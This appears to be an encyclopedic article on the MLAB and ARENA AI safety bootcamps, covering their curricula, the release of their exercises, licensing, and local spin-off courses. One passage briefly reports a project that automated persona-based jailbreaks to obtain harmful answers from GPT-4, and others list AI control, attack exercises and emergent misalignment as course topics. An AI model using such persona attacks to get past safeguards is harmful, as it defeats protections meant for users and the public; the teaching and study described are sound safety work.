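# Open publication and reuse of AI safety bootcamp materials, from MLAB to ARENA

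## MLAB, ARENA and how their teaching materials became available

An AI safety bootcamp is a short, full-time course for people who can already program. It teaches them to build, train and inspect neural networks so that they can do research on making AI systems safe. Participants spend most of the day writing code, while people in an AI safety reading course mainly discuss papers and arguments. Bootcamps teach machine learning engineering, which means turning a description of a model or training method into working code and debugging it.

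Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization in Berkeley, California, ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) twice, in January and August 2022. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp in London, drew on MLAB's curriculum and scheduled its ninth iteration for autumn 2026. Both courses consist mostly of coding exercises. Redwood at first shared its exercises only with the people it admitted, while ARENA put its own online for anyone to study or teach from.

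### Why MLAB taught through small implementations

On 3 November 2021, Habryka and Buck (2021) announced the first run in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. They offered about 20 people three weeks of intensive learning. "Buck" is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. Redwood and its co-organizer, Lightcone Infrastructure, paid for travel, housing and food, and gave each participant a desktop computer with the software already set up.

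Six months later, Shlegeris explained the teaching method in the call for the second run, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022). Participants implement small things in a carefully planned order, instead of reading papers or trying to replicate a whole paper at once. Shlegeris believed that people learn much faster this way because they get "way faster feedback loops".

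Someone who writes a single layer of a network can run it within minutes and check the output, and any error is almost certainly in the few lines just written. Replicating a whole paper may involve training a model for days before finding that the result does not match, and the fault could be in the data, the model, the training code or the paper itself.

The evidence for this was thin, though. Shlegeris and Nadeau reported that in a survey at the end of the first run, many participants said they were surprised by how much they liked the focus on implementing things. That shows that people who had chosen the course enjoyed it, but not whether they learned faster than they would have from papers. Shlegeris also attributed part of the preference to personal views about how to do machine learning research, which he described as "slightly unusual among ML people".

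Participants were also surprised by how little of the main curriculum dealt with alignment. Shlegeris had left it out on purpose because he thought alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge to alignment later. The one exception was interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, which he considered a good way to understand the systems better whatever research came afterward. Participants discussed alignment in question sessions with researchers and in casual conversation.

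Participants spent about eight hours a day pair programming (two people working on one piece of code), five or six days a week, in addition to lectures and readings. Redwood wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, and it warned them that not everyone would finish every exercise.

### The syllabus, week by week

Before arriving, participants practiced array programming in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks. Array programming means applying one operation to a whole grid of numbers at once instead of looping over them.

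In week 1, participants wrote a renderer, a program that turns a description of a scene into an image, purely as practice with arrays. They built ResNet, a network that labels photographs, and then tried interpretability techniques on it. They implemented stochastic gradient descent and other optimizers, which adjust a network's numbers during training, and used remote machines to search for good training settings. They also wrote a simple clone of part of PyTorch, concentrating on backpropagation, which calculates how much each number in the network contributed to an error. An optional extra day covered programming graphics chips directly in CUDA, with PyTorch's speed as the target.

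In the ResNet exercise, the best example of the method, participants write every layer from scratch, including the convolutions, normalization and final classifier. ResNet's characteristic block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so given *x* it returns roughly *x* + *F*(*x*), where *F* stands for those layers. Participants then load the weights, the millions of numbers that someone else's training run produced, into the network they wrote.

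Loading the weights lets participants test their code in two ways. If a layer has the wrong dimensions, the weights do not fit and the program stops with an error. Mistakes that leave the dimensions intact show up when the network is run on a photograph and produces an absurd label. For example, a participant who forgets to add *x* back can often still load all the weights, because the addition has no weights of its own. Both tests take seconds and require no training run.

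Week 2 covered transformers, the design behind modern language models. Participants built BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and loaded its real weights in the same way. They also built GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, and implemented beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations during text generation. They fine-tuned both models (trained them further on a narrower task) and examined GPT-2's internals with interpretability tools. The week also introduced data-parallel training, in which several chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of the data.

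Week 3 covered two other ways of spreading a model over many chips: pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers on different chips, and tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within a layer. Participants then studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. They implemented DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that earned a reward. They also applied these kinds of methods to language models, did more interpretability work, and could take an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds internally. An optional fourth week was for final projects and conversations with alignment researchers.

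In *Technical AI Alignment*, Conmy, a participant, describes an experiment that came out of the third week's material. Conmy rewarded a pretrained language model for the number of full stops in its text. Of ten completions of "Good morning", three became rows of full stops, as intended. By Conmy's count, the other seven turned political, with lines about President Trump and British ministers. Conmy guessed that this might be because news stories have shorter sentences, but found the explanation unconvincing and posted a notebook so that others could repeat the experiment. The exercise can be done in an afternoon and produces a real example of a system doing something its designer didn't want.

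The syllabus had changed considerably from the November 2021 draft, which listed PyTorch, building transformers and training transformers, but did not mention reinforcement learning or interpretability. The organizers expected to add more systematic interpretability content for the second run because Redwood had spent the months in between doing its own research on transformers.

### How people outside the course got the files

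Redwood enlarged the first MLAB from 20 places to 30. About 500 people applied, and 28 took part. Readers of an online forum discussed organizing a remote version for people who did not get a place, if Redwood would share the curriculum. One of them opened a chat server where people could start with the brief outline already available.

Requests to Redwood itself appear in the comments under its two calls. On 4 November 2021, the day after the first call, a reader asked whether the organizers would record the sessions and put them online. The reply the next day mentioned possible future runs but not recordings. On 7 May 2022, under the second call, another reader asked for the curriculum for "asynchronous solo progress", perhaps as a repository on GitHub, the website where programmers most often share code. A day later, a third reader wrote that they were thinking about an unofficial version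 in Finland, for which the files would be useful. On 7 July 2022, someone asked again whether the material was available without the course, and later edited the comment to add that it was not public.

Redwood Research next made the curriculum available on request. On its program page, it lists both runs, states that it has no current plans for another, and invites readers to request the curriculum. The page is undated but refers to the August 2022 run as past. Redwood gave no reason, there or in either call, for restricting access. Despite the restriction, two spin-off courses outside Redwood, the Winter ML Bootcamp (WMLB) and the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB), taught versions of the curriculum.

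The MLAB files became public at some point, but the date is undocumented. The GitHub profile of taoroalin, whose stated affiliation is Redwood Research, lists the repository redwoodresearch/mlab as public, with 39 forks (copies that other users have made in their own accounts). The repository's exact relation to the syllabus of either run is also undocumented. The profile shows only the bootcamp's name and the main file format, Jupyter Notebook, which combines explanatory text with runnable code.

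BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity, thinks people underestimate how much it matters whether someone can download a file or has to ask for it. Explaining its decision to publish more of its internal material, it argues that "minor inconveniences like hiding information behind an email request" turn many people away. It expects the effect to be strongest among newcomers, who are less likely to feel part of the community and therefore less able to ask for help. BlueDot also wanted to save its own time, since people who can find an answer themselves do not write in for it. It released session plans, guidance and training for discussion leaders, and its software under an open-source license, partly so that others could run local versions of its courses.

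BlueDot doesn't count the people put off by having to request materials by email, and a count would be hard to get because people who give up without asking leave no record. The comments on the MLAB calls also miss such people, since they came from those confident enough to post on a forum that the organizers read. One commenter was a graduate of App Academy, where Shlegeris had also studied. The comments show that some people wanted the files, including at least one who wanted to teach from them. If BlueDot is right about newcomers, more people wanted the files than the comments suggest.

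### ARENA's origins and its iterations

Callum McDougall founded ARENA. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) lists the sources of its curriculum as MLAB, a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and feedback from ARENA's first iteration, which had also drawn heavily on both. Much of the interpretability material came from the open-source work of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. ARENA's debt to MLAB was clear enough that participants could plan around it. Someone who had already taken WMLB asked at what point to join, and was told under ARENA's April 2023 call for applicants that the first weeks of the courses matched closely and that some way into the second week would probably suit.

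McDougall and O'Rourke give no date for the first iteration. The second ran for six weeks in a London office that it shared with MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors. It had four chapters of exercises:

- prerequisites, including neural networks and backpropagation (5 days)
- transformers and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network (8 days)
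- reinforcement learning (7 days)
- training at scale, on the use of many chips at once (4 days)

The remaining time went to capstone projects, in which participants investigated a question of their own.

For its third iteration, ARENA cut the course to four weeks, made the first week optional, and moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that houses several safety organizations, where it has stayed. ARENA advertised the fourth iteration as lasting four to five weeks, depending on whether a participant takes the optional week, and the length has not changed since. The sixth iteration had 27 participants, according to ARENA, and the other recent cohorts were of similar size.

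| Iteration | Dates | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 22 May to 30 June 2023 | Six weeks |
| 3.0 | 8 January to 2 February 2024 | Four weeks; first at LISA; 10 to 15 people expected in person |
| 4.0 | 2 September to 4 October 2024 | Course now included a chapter on evaluations |
| 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May 2025 | 28 participants |
| 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | 27 participants |
| 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | 29 participants |
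| 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 26 participants completed the course |
| 9.0 | 5 October to 6 November 2026 (as scheduled) | About 30 places |

ARENA's leadership has changed. McDougall was the contact for the second iteration and wrote its report with Kathryn O'Rourke. By the fifth, in spring 2025, James Hindmarch was program lead and Joly Scriven was operations lead, and ARENA reported that James Fox had become an adviser. ARENA reported that Hindmarch and Scriven still held those posts for the eighth iteration in mid-2026, with David Quarel as head teaching assistant and Fox as an adviser. McDougall, by then at Google DeepMind, continued to teach, give talks and write new exercises.

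### What ARENA teaches in 2026, and where it keeps the files

The first three weeks of the program that ARENA announced for its ninth iteration, in 2026, resemble MLAB. The optional first week covers PyTorch, optimization and backpropagation. In the second, participants build their own GPT-2 and then study its internals, and the third covers reinforcement learning. The methods are newer, and now include reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks and grades the model's answers.

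The fourth week covers evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, a topic with no counterpart in the MLAB syllabus. Participants build a multiple-choice benchmark and test current models on it with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They then build agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions, and can go on to AI control, which looks for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. The course ends with a week of capstone projects.

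ARENA no longer has a chapter on training at scale, which took up parts of two weeks at MLAB. Participants in 2023 gave the chapter's structure a median score of 5 out of 10, and McDougall and O'Rourke decided to move the most important parts into other chapters. An organizer who taught the 2022 MLAB syllabus unchanged would spend days on parallel training material that ARENA has since dropped or moved, and would teach nothing on evaluations or agents.

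After the seventh iteration, ARENA completed what it called its biggest expansion so far. McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each taking one or two days. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. ARENA said such revisions were needed because methods in the field can become obsolete "within a matter of months", and it hoped to hire a full-time developer for the material.

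In April 2023, ARENA said only that it would "likely" make at least some of its material available for self-study. Readers made the same kinds of requests that Redwood had received. One could not find the full curriculum on the website, and another, who ran a training program for a school's AI safety club, asked for a repository with any of the lessons. This time, the files were released soon after. By 26 September 2023, the site with the exercises had drawn more than 2,800 unique visitors, and a Slack chat group for people studying the material had over 300 members.

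ARENA also keeps the exercises in a public GitHub repository, with instructions for installing the course and proposing changes to it. Until early 2026, the chapters were on separate web pages. ARENA has since moved everything to one new site for people studying alone and outside programs that teach from the material. The old pages remain online to keep existing links working, but ARENA no longer updates them, so an organizer who follows a link from an older syllabus may find outdated exercises.

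## Choosing what to publish and writing exercises that others can run

### Whether to teach attacks, evaluations and oversight in public

In September 2023, when its first exercises were already online, ARENA planned to leave three subjects out of its next course: adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave), evaluations, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly). McDougall and O'Rourke wanted to work more with experts in these areas first, and they worried that good public teaching material might affect capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. Speeding up that work could leave less time to make the systems safe. Participants could still choose these subjects if they wanted to replicate a paper.

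ARENA was teaching evaluations a year later. By then it had expert help from Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior. Apollo's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* recommends ARENA's exercises on getting language models to write test questions, and discloses that Apollo helped develop them. ARENA's later reports describe the chapter but don't explain what became of the worry about capabilities. The change may also have been narrower than it looks, since participants were still asking in mid-2026 for material on scalable oversight and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

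ARENA's admissions policy supports the case for holding material back. ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to work on safety, and acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply equally to general AI development. But anyone can copy its public repository, which had 777 forks by 12 August 2026, according to Kaieda's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). ARENA could not recall those copies if it regretted publishing a chapter. The evaluations week also teaches people to build agents, which is useful to anyone making an AI product. Attack exercises could do harm more directly. In one project from ARENA's second iteration, participants automated a way around models' safeguards by getting the models to adopt personas, and obtained harmful answers from GPT-4 and two other models.

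The capabilities objection applies at least as well to what ARENA had already published. Someone who wants to build stronger models will get more from exercises on transformers and reinforcement learning than from exercises on testing models. ARENA has since added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers use to make models better at mathematics and coding. An organizer who takes the objection seriously should probably apply it to those chapters first.

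McDougall and O'Rourke thought mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programs like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it. If they were right, withholding material on evaluations also has a drawback, because it steers newcomers away from the subject. ARENA says on its page for outside learners that it published its resources because it had far more applicants than places and the field needed ways to train people at scale.

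ARENA has not measured either effect. The case for publishing the evaluations chapter still looks stronger, since much of it covers how to test models and relies on public software. Whether to publish attack exercises is harder to decide, because a participant who finishes them may have a working attack.

### From existing code to a set of exercises

McDougall writes new exercises in three steps: he finds existing code, replicates the result in a notebook, and turns the notebook into exercises.

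He looks for topics that researchers are actively working on, that teach both theory and coding, and that don't need much computing power. He decided against causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model stores a fact, partly because research on it had slowed. It also seemed unsatisfying to implement, since students would mostly follow one exact procedure with few new ideas.

For the first step, a self-contained notebook with output that is easy to see is ideal. McDougall used a notebook from Anthropic as the basis for his exercises on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. For function vectors, which are internal signals that cause a model to perform a particular task, he had a demonstration of the software but worked mostly from the paper. He could ask some of its authors questions, which many exercise writers won't be able to do.

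In the second step, McDougall works through the material until he understands it, borrowing code wherever he can. Between blocks of code, he writes shorthand explanations for himself and later polishes them for students. He puts most of the code into heavily annotated functions, so each block has about one to four lines outside them. Students need the annotations when they read the solutions, and writing them helps him notice when a function does several jobs and should become several exercises. For each of the three sets he uses as examples, most of the replication took one intense weekend, but he already knew some of the material, so a newcomer should allow longer.

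In the third step, McDougall rereads the notebook as a student would. He asks which ideas he needed for each piece of code and tries to write exercises that test one idea at a time. In the superposition notebook, for example, a plotting function also calculated how much of a dimension each stored concept took up. Students could easily have missed this calculation, so McDougall moved it out of the function and made it an exercise. When working on function vectors, he was confused about the difference between performing two operations in sequence and together. He drew himself a diagram, which he later included in the course beside an exercise on combining the two.

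### A worked example: finding the indirect object

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Choosing the right name is called indirect object identification (IOI), and GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, is good at it. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood, worked out which parts of the model perform this task. Interpretability researchers call such a set of parts a circuit.

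McDougall learned about the circuit from a talk at the second MLAB and later explained it to participants at WMLB. He started from the code in Neel Nanda's demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models. Nanda kept the code simple and generic so that people could copy it into their own projects.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. A head moves information from earlier words to later ones and adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model turns the final total into a score for every possible next word. To measure how well it does on the example, participants subtract one score from another:

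*D* = score("Mary") − score("John")

To test whether a head matters, they could replace its output with what it produces on a different sentence and see whether *D* falls. But the replacement also changes what later heads receive. A drop in *D* would not tell them whether the head favors "Mary" directly or passes information to another head that does. Path patching separates the two possibilities. In its simplest form, it works like this:

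1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every head's output. Do the same for a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Charlie went to the store, Bob gave a drink to".
2. Run the original sentence again, but give one head its saved output from the altered sentence. Hold every other head to its saved output from the original.
3. Calculate *D* from the final value of the residual stream.

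The other heads cannot react, so any change in *D* reached the final total without passing through them. If *D* falls from 3 to 2, the head was, by this measure, directly responsible for one of the three points. Repeating the test for all 144 heads gives a 12-by-12 grid, where a few heads in the later layers stand out. Researchers call them name movers because they copy the name into the answer.

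Participants next find out what determines which name the name movers copy. This is harder because the path now ends at another head, in the middle of the network. Participants have to record the input that head would have received, then run the model a fourth time with that input in place. Each head also has three kinds of input. Queries and keys determine which words it attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. In its course notes on the same circuit, the Bau Lab at Northeastern University recommends patching the three separately to see which has the largest effect.

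While writing functions for these variants, McDougall found that some were getting quite complicated, so he made the first exercise the path from a single component to the final residual stream. Participants can learn to replace one output and freeze the rest before they deal with receiving heads or their three inputs. He later combined the variants in one function, which reproduces a bar chart from the original paper.

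A known circuit also lets people working without a teacher check their results against the published ones. Researchers make the same comparison. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents a newer technique and checks that it recovers the same circuit. The paper also notes that path patching can change several paths at once when they share a connection, a weakness that organizers teaching the exercise should probably mention.

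### Objectives, hints, results and computing limits

McDougall begins each section with three to six learning objectives, which tell students what to expect and which ideas to keep in mind. He tries to end each one with a plot or some output from a language model, which is more satisfying than passing a test. If something held him up during the replication, he usually turns it into a hint.

Hints of this kind miss some beginners' mistakes because experienced programmers no longer make them. Kaieda, studying the exercises alone, could follow the mathematics but kept losing track of the shapes of arrays as the code rearranged their dimensions. An author who can easily keep track of shapes may never think to write a hint about them, but would quickly notice the problem by watching someone else attempt the exercise.

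The computing power an exercise needs limits who can run it. Kaieda, working on a Mac with an Apple chip, found that a small model ran fast enough without the graphics processor. One interpretability set includes sections that use larger models, such as Google's Gemma, which may need more memory. ARENA's setup page explains how to rent a graphics processor for these. Learners can also use Google Colab, which runs notebooks in a web browser, so they can try a first exercise without installing anything.

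### One master file, and what happens to a correction

ARENA's learners want each exercise set as a notebook with gaps to fill in, a second notebook with the answers, and a web page to read. In the 2024 version of its repository, ARENA kept one master Python file per exercise set and generated the notebooks, web pages and solutions from it. *New ARENA material*, McDougall's early 2026 announcement, says the new website still generates its pages directly from the exercise files in the repository.

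Suppose the provided solution to the first path patching exercise subtracts the scores in the wrong order, so that helpful heads appear harmful. A learner notices that the grid has the opposite sign from the one in the paper and reports it, perhaps in the Slack channel for mistakes that ARENA gave remote participants in its third iteration. A maintainer corrects the line in the master file and regenerates everything, which fixes the answer notebook, the solutions file and the web page. If the maintainer had corrected only the notebook, the error would have stayed on the web page and returned to the notebook the next time someone regenerated it.

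Someone who opens a fresh notebook from the website gets the correction automatically, but someone who downloaded the repository has to fetch the update. The setup page advises these learners to work in a copy of the notebook, because an update would overwrite their answers. The copy keeps the error unless they fix it by hand. A local group teaching from its own fork has the same problem, so it should check for corrections shortly before each course.

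Text outside the master files can also become inconsistent. Kaieda found that the repository's introductory page listed everything after the first two interpretability sets as optional, while the website made no such distinction, and it was unclear which was right. Generating files from one source also doesn't protect against changes in outside software. When Kaieda installed the listed packages by hand, two that a later exercise needed were missing. Kaieda recommends using ARENA's installation script and checking that each chapter's packages load before starting the chapter.

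### What people may do with files that have no license

Kaieda reported in August 2026 that ARENA's repository had no license file and that GitHub's data listed no license for it. Open Source Guides' *Understanding the legal implications of open source* warns that making a project public doesn't license it. According to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, ordinary copyright applies when there is no license, and "no one may reproduce, distribute, or create derivative works".

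There are exceptions. As Choose a License explains, anyone who publishes code in a public GitHub repository has accepted terms that let other users view and fork it. Copyright law may also permit some uses without permission, depending on the country. For someone who wants to teach from ARENA's exercises, the position is roughly this:

| Use | Position without a license |
|---|---|
| Sending participants to ARENA's website or repository | No copying by the organizer, so the safest option |
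| Viewing or forking the repository on GitHub | GitHub's terms allow it |
| Downloading the files to study | ARENA's instructions invite it, but there is no formal license |
| Handing out edited versions, translating exercises or republishing solutions | Ask first, unless an exception in copyright law applies |

Kaieda was cautious and summarized the chapters without reproducing any exercises or solutions. ARENA wants other programs to teach its material, so a dispute with one of them seems unlikely. A careful organizer still has to write and ask, as ML4Good did in 2023 before using parts of the course. That brings back some of the inconvenience that ARENA removed by putting the files online.

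Adding a license now could take some work. According to Open Source Guides, contributions made without a license or other agreement belong exclusively to the people who wrote them. ARENA would need to check the terms for everything it took from MLAB and Nanda, and perhaps get agreement from its own contributors. Choosing a license is much easier before other people start contributing.

MLAB's public repository and Redwood Research's offer of access on request do not give permission to republish the files either, so reusers should look for a license file or ask Redwood. BlueDot Impact avoids much of this uncertainty by telling local groups which of its published materials they may use. It also tells them that it will not host the software or train facilitators for them.

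### How weak exercises show up in feedback

At the end of ARENA's second iteration, participants rated how well structured each chapter was. The median rating was 9 out of 10 for transformers and interpretability, 6 for reinforcement learning, and 5 for training at scale. McDougall and O'Rourke thought a large factor was that the two lower-rated chapters had been tested less with users. Participants also complained that parts of the material relied on ready-made libraries that hid the details they wanted to understand.

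The ratings fit the idea that user testing improves exercises, but they don't prove it. Participants may have come mainly for interpretability, and they may have rated the later chapters lower because they were tired. The group was also small; other questions in the same survey drew 15 or 16 answers. A chapter can also be valuable despite poor structure. Most participants said they could not have learned the training at scale material without ARENA, even though it had the lowest rating for structure.

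The evaluations chapter later became a weak part of the course. After its fifth iteration, in 2025, ARENA said the chapter's first day, on designing evaluations, and its fourth, on building agents, needed improvement. ARENA reported that participants in mid-2026 often found the exercises less polished than those in earlier weeks and said they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. They wanted to know what separates a good evaluation from a bad one, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. Only one of the 26 participants chose evaluations as their favorite part of the course.

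Yet the same participants' average confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, and no other technical week ended with a higher score for its subject. The confidence scores alone would not have revealed the complaints. The lack of feedback is partly due to the subject, because a badly designed evaluation can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Exercise authors could include some flawed evaluations for participants to diagnose, with worked explanations of the flaws.

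Pacing problems are easier to spot. In the same cohort, some participants said they got through only about half of the interpretability material, and some of the new alignment science sets took longer than a day. Daily feedback forms, which ARENA already uses, can catch such problems in time to adjust the schedule.

### Keeping the exercises current in 2025 and 2026

After the 2025 course, ARENA began planning material on AI control and technical governance, and listed fine-tuning and the training of reasoning models as other gaps. The new material in 2026 included McDougall's alignment science chapter, Quarel's exercises on verifiable rewards, and Hindmarch's exercises on control.

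McDougall still started from existing code when he wrote exercises on activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The exercises closely follow a published demonstration notebook, but he added a harder one in which students build the main function themselves. He also split an older interpretability set in two because it had grown too long. He first put the new material on a separate branch of the repository, where people could try it before he merged it into the main branch.

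The alignment science sets don't depend on one another, although some introduce ideas that later ones expand on. ARENA can therefore replace an outdated set without rewriting the rest of the chapter, and an organizer with two spare days can choose two sets.

ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without AI coding assistants, because people understand operations such as attention better when they write the code themselves. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall now leans toward letting more people use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues that the course still offers things that a coding agent and a research paper don't, such as tested notebooks, explanations of how topics fit together, and practice in noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. In one exercise, students get a failed attempt to steer a model's behavior and have to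 work out why it failed. Using assistants this way seems sensible for experienced programmers, but beginners who let an assistant fill in the code may lose the practice the exercises were designed to give them.

McDougall said in the same announcement that he would not write more material in the short to medium term. He invited someone else to write exercises on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Participants in the mid-2026 cohort were still asking for that topic.

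## Running a local bootcamp from the published materials

### Cutting MLAB to two weeks

Groups that taught MLAB outside Redwood usually had less than three weeks. The first Cambridge camp ran for nine days, from 2 to 10 January 2023. Barnard, Hardie and colleagues based it on MLAB's first two weeks and designed it for people with little or no machine learning experience. They offered mentors £200 a day to answer questions and suggested that applicants from the United States and Canada also try WMLB.

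In February 2023, *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023) set out a plan of ten working days. For a longer camp that spring, the Cambridge organizers took topics from all three weeks of MLAB, the first two of which include no reinforcement learning. A group in Oxford scheduled a version for just under ten people, to start that September. Rio P, one of the Oxford organizers, said they had condensed the curriculum in a similar way to WMLB, so the Oxford plan is probably a good guide to what WMLB taught.

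| Working day | Cambridge, spring 2023 | Oxford, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple renderer | Simple renderer |
| 2 | Convolutions | ResNet |
| 3 | ResNet | Backpropagation |
| 4 | Backpropagation | Optimizers and searching for training settings |
| 5 | Optimizers and searching for training settings | GPT, and generating text with it |
| 6 | GPT | Transformer interpretability |
| 7 | Transformer interpretability | Transformer interpretability |
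| 8 | Transformer interpretability | Interpretability on small algorithmic tasks |
| 9 | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, including DQN |
| 10 | Reinforcement learning | Policy gradient methods |

Neither plan includes BERT, fine-tuning or training across several chips, which took up much of MLAB's second and third weeks. Both also leave out the final projects and the optional days on CUDA and eliciting latent knowledge. Beginners lost little by skipping parallel training, which ARENA later dropped too. Dropping the projects probably mattered more, because participants could finish two weeks of guided exercises without choosing a question or designing an experiment.

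The two plans differ mainly in how quickly they reach transformers. Cambridge participants spent a day on convolutions before building ResNet, which suits a course that expected no machine learning experience. The Oxford organizers skipped that day and added a third day of interpretability.

Rio P also marked which exercises needed a GPU. Only ResNet, hyperparameter search and text generation ran better with one, so a group with little money could teach most of the course on ordinary laptops.

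The organizers couldn't cut back on teachers as easily. Oxford planned two or three teaching assistants (TAs) for its small group. In Cambridge, TAs debugged code, explained concepts, gave short morning lectures and helped set up the servers. They had to work through the curriculum before the camp. They also answered questions online for a week or two beforehand, while participants completed 12 to 24 hours of compulsory preparation.

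### Shorter and slower versions of ARENA

In January 2025, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) launched ARBOx, a two-week course based on ARENA. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) describes a condensed ARENA syllabus, inspired by CaMLAB, in which participants build GPT-2 small and replicate a paper or two. One suggested paper is Redwood's on indirect object identification. The course also briefly introduces reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers.

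OAISI has kept this format while updating some of the content. For the fourth ARBOx, in June and July 2026, OAISI (2026) planned morning lectures and afternoon pair programming with TAs. Its list of likely topics included steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity, and emergent misalignment, but not ARENA's evaluations week.

A two-week course fits between New Year and the start of Oxford's term. James Lester, who worked on the second and third courses, reported that 14 of 19 people surveyed after the second were happy with its length and the other five wanted more time. Lester accepted that many participants get over 40% of ARENA's value in 40% of the time, but thought most people who could spare five weeks would learn more by spending them at ARENA.

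ML4Good cut the technical material further to make room for other subjects. It credits both MLAB and ARENA in its repository. Some of the exercises there come in normal and hard versions, which helps when participants differ in experience. The repository also includes an exercise on attacking image classifiers, a type of material ARENA had hesitated to publish.

At ML4Good's ten-day camp in Germany in 2024, participants spent about half their time on non-technical sessions, including forecasting and governance. By 2026, ML4Good's camps lasted eight days and were split into a technical track and a governance and strategy track. In *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp*, someone with a project management background who attended a governance camp in Lyon advises people without machine learning experience to expect more reading than building. The attendee also warns that the camp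 is probably too broad for anyone already set on alignment research.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), in Australia, taught ARENA's curriculum at a slower pace for people who couldn't leave their jobs or families. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025. Each Saturday covered about one day of ARENA, as Gardner-Challis and Castaing explain in *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so TARA left out reinforcement learning and kept the last three weeks for projects. Several participants said they missed the reinforcement learning content.

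Of TARA's 21 participants, 19 finished. Each had paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back for attending at least ten sessions and completing a project. They worked with a different partner every week while a TA helped remotely. Some felt a mismatch in skill held them back. Gardner-Challis and Castaing hadn't interviewed applicants and said they would consider adding interviews and coding tests.

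TARA's first course cost A$18,880, or about A$900 per participant, with free venues and volunteer organizers. Larger versions need more paid staff. Kyriacos (2026) reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* that TARA had accepted about 75 people across six Asia-Pacific cities for its first round of 2026. For the second round, TARA offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week and required them to have completed most or all of ARENA (*One week left*, 2026). Over 14 weeks, one teacher would cost about A$14,600, more than three-quarters of the total cost of the first course.

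### Planning FAEB in a month

Other groups have taught ARENA online, including the Cohere Labs community in 2024. The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp (FAEB) combined five weeks of remote study with a week in person. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, by FAEB's organizers Vili and Dmitrii, describes their decisions and mistakes in unusual detail.

Vili, a mathematics PhD student at Aalto University in Finland, had a place on ARENA's fifth iteration. Dmitrii, a computer science undergraduate there, had been organizing local AI safety events. Several people in Finland wanted to study ARENA, and Effective Altruism (EA) Finland was offering money for summer projects, so Dmitrii proposed a formal course. Vili agreed to teach part-time if Dmitrii handled all operations.

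On 13 May 2025, while ARENA's fifth iteration was still running, the organisers decided to go ahead with the course and set the start for 16 June. They now recommend preparing for at least three months, especially if the course needs outside funding.

Limited time and money ruled out six weeks in person. Participants could do ARENA's exercises at home because most have a set answer, so the organizers saved the in-person week for projects. They aimed for a dropout rate of at most 33%, which people who had run similar courses called respectable, and an average satisfaction rating of 8 out of 10.

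Many people who can't attend a long residential course can't study full-time at home either. FAEB therefore offered a full-time track covering all the ARENA material and a part-time track, for which Vili met each participant to choose a suitable subset. He hesitated to offer the part-time track because he knew how strenuous the exercises were, but later called it "100% the right choice". About half the cohort chose each track.

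Applicants who passed the first stage had a 30-minute interview and a 60-minute coding test. The organizers considered saving money on the test, but decided that a course that was almost entirely programming required one, and spent $200 on a commercial platform. Vili did every interview himself because he knew what the course would demand. He asked about other obligations and, as a rough sign of commitment, whether applicants would pay for their own flight to Finland. The flight question also favored people who could afford it. All 13 people who received offers accepted.

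### Teaching FAEB remotely

FAEB used the same computing setup that ARENA uses for its own courses. The organizer rents virtual machines from RunPod, and participants connect to them over the internet. Nicky Pochinkov, who also looked after ARENA's computing in mid-2026, helped Vili set it up. Some participants used their own computers, and Google Colab would have worked in principle. But the rented machines were popular, and Vili and Dmitrii strongly recommend this setup to anyone teaching the curriculum.

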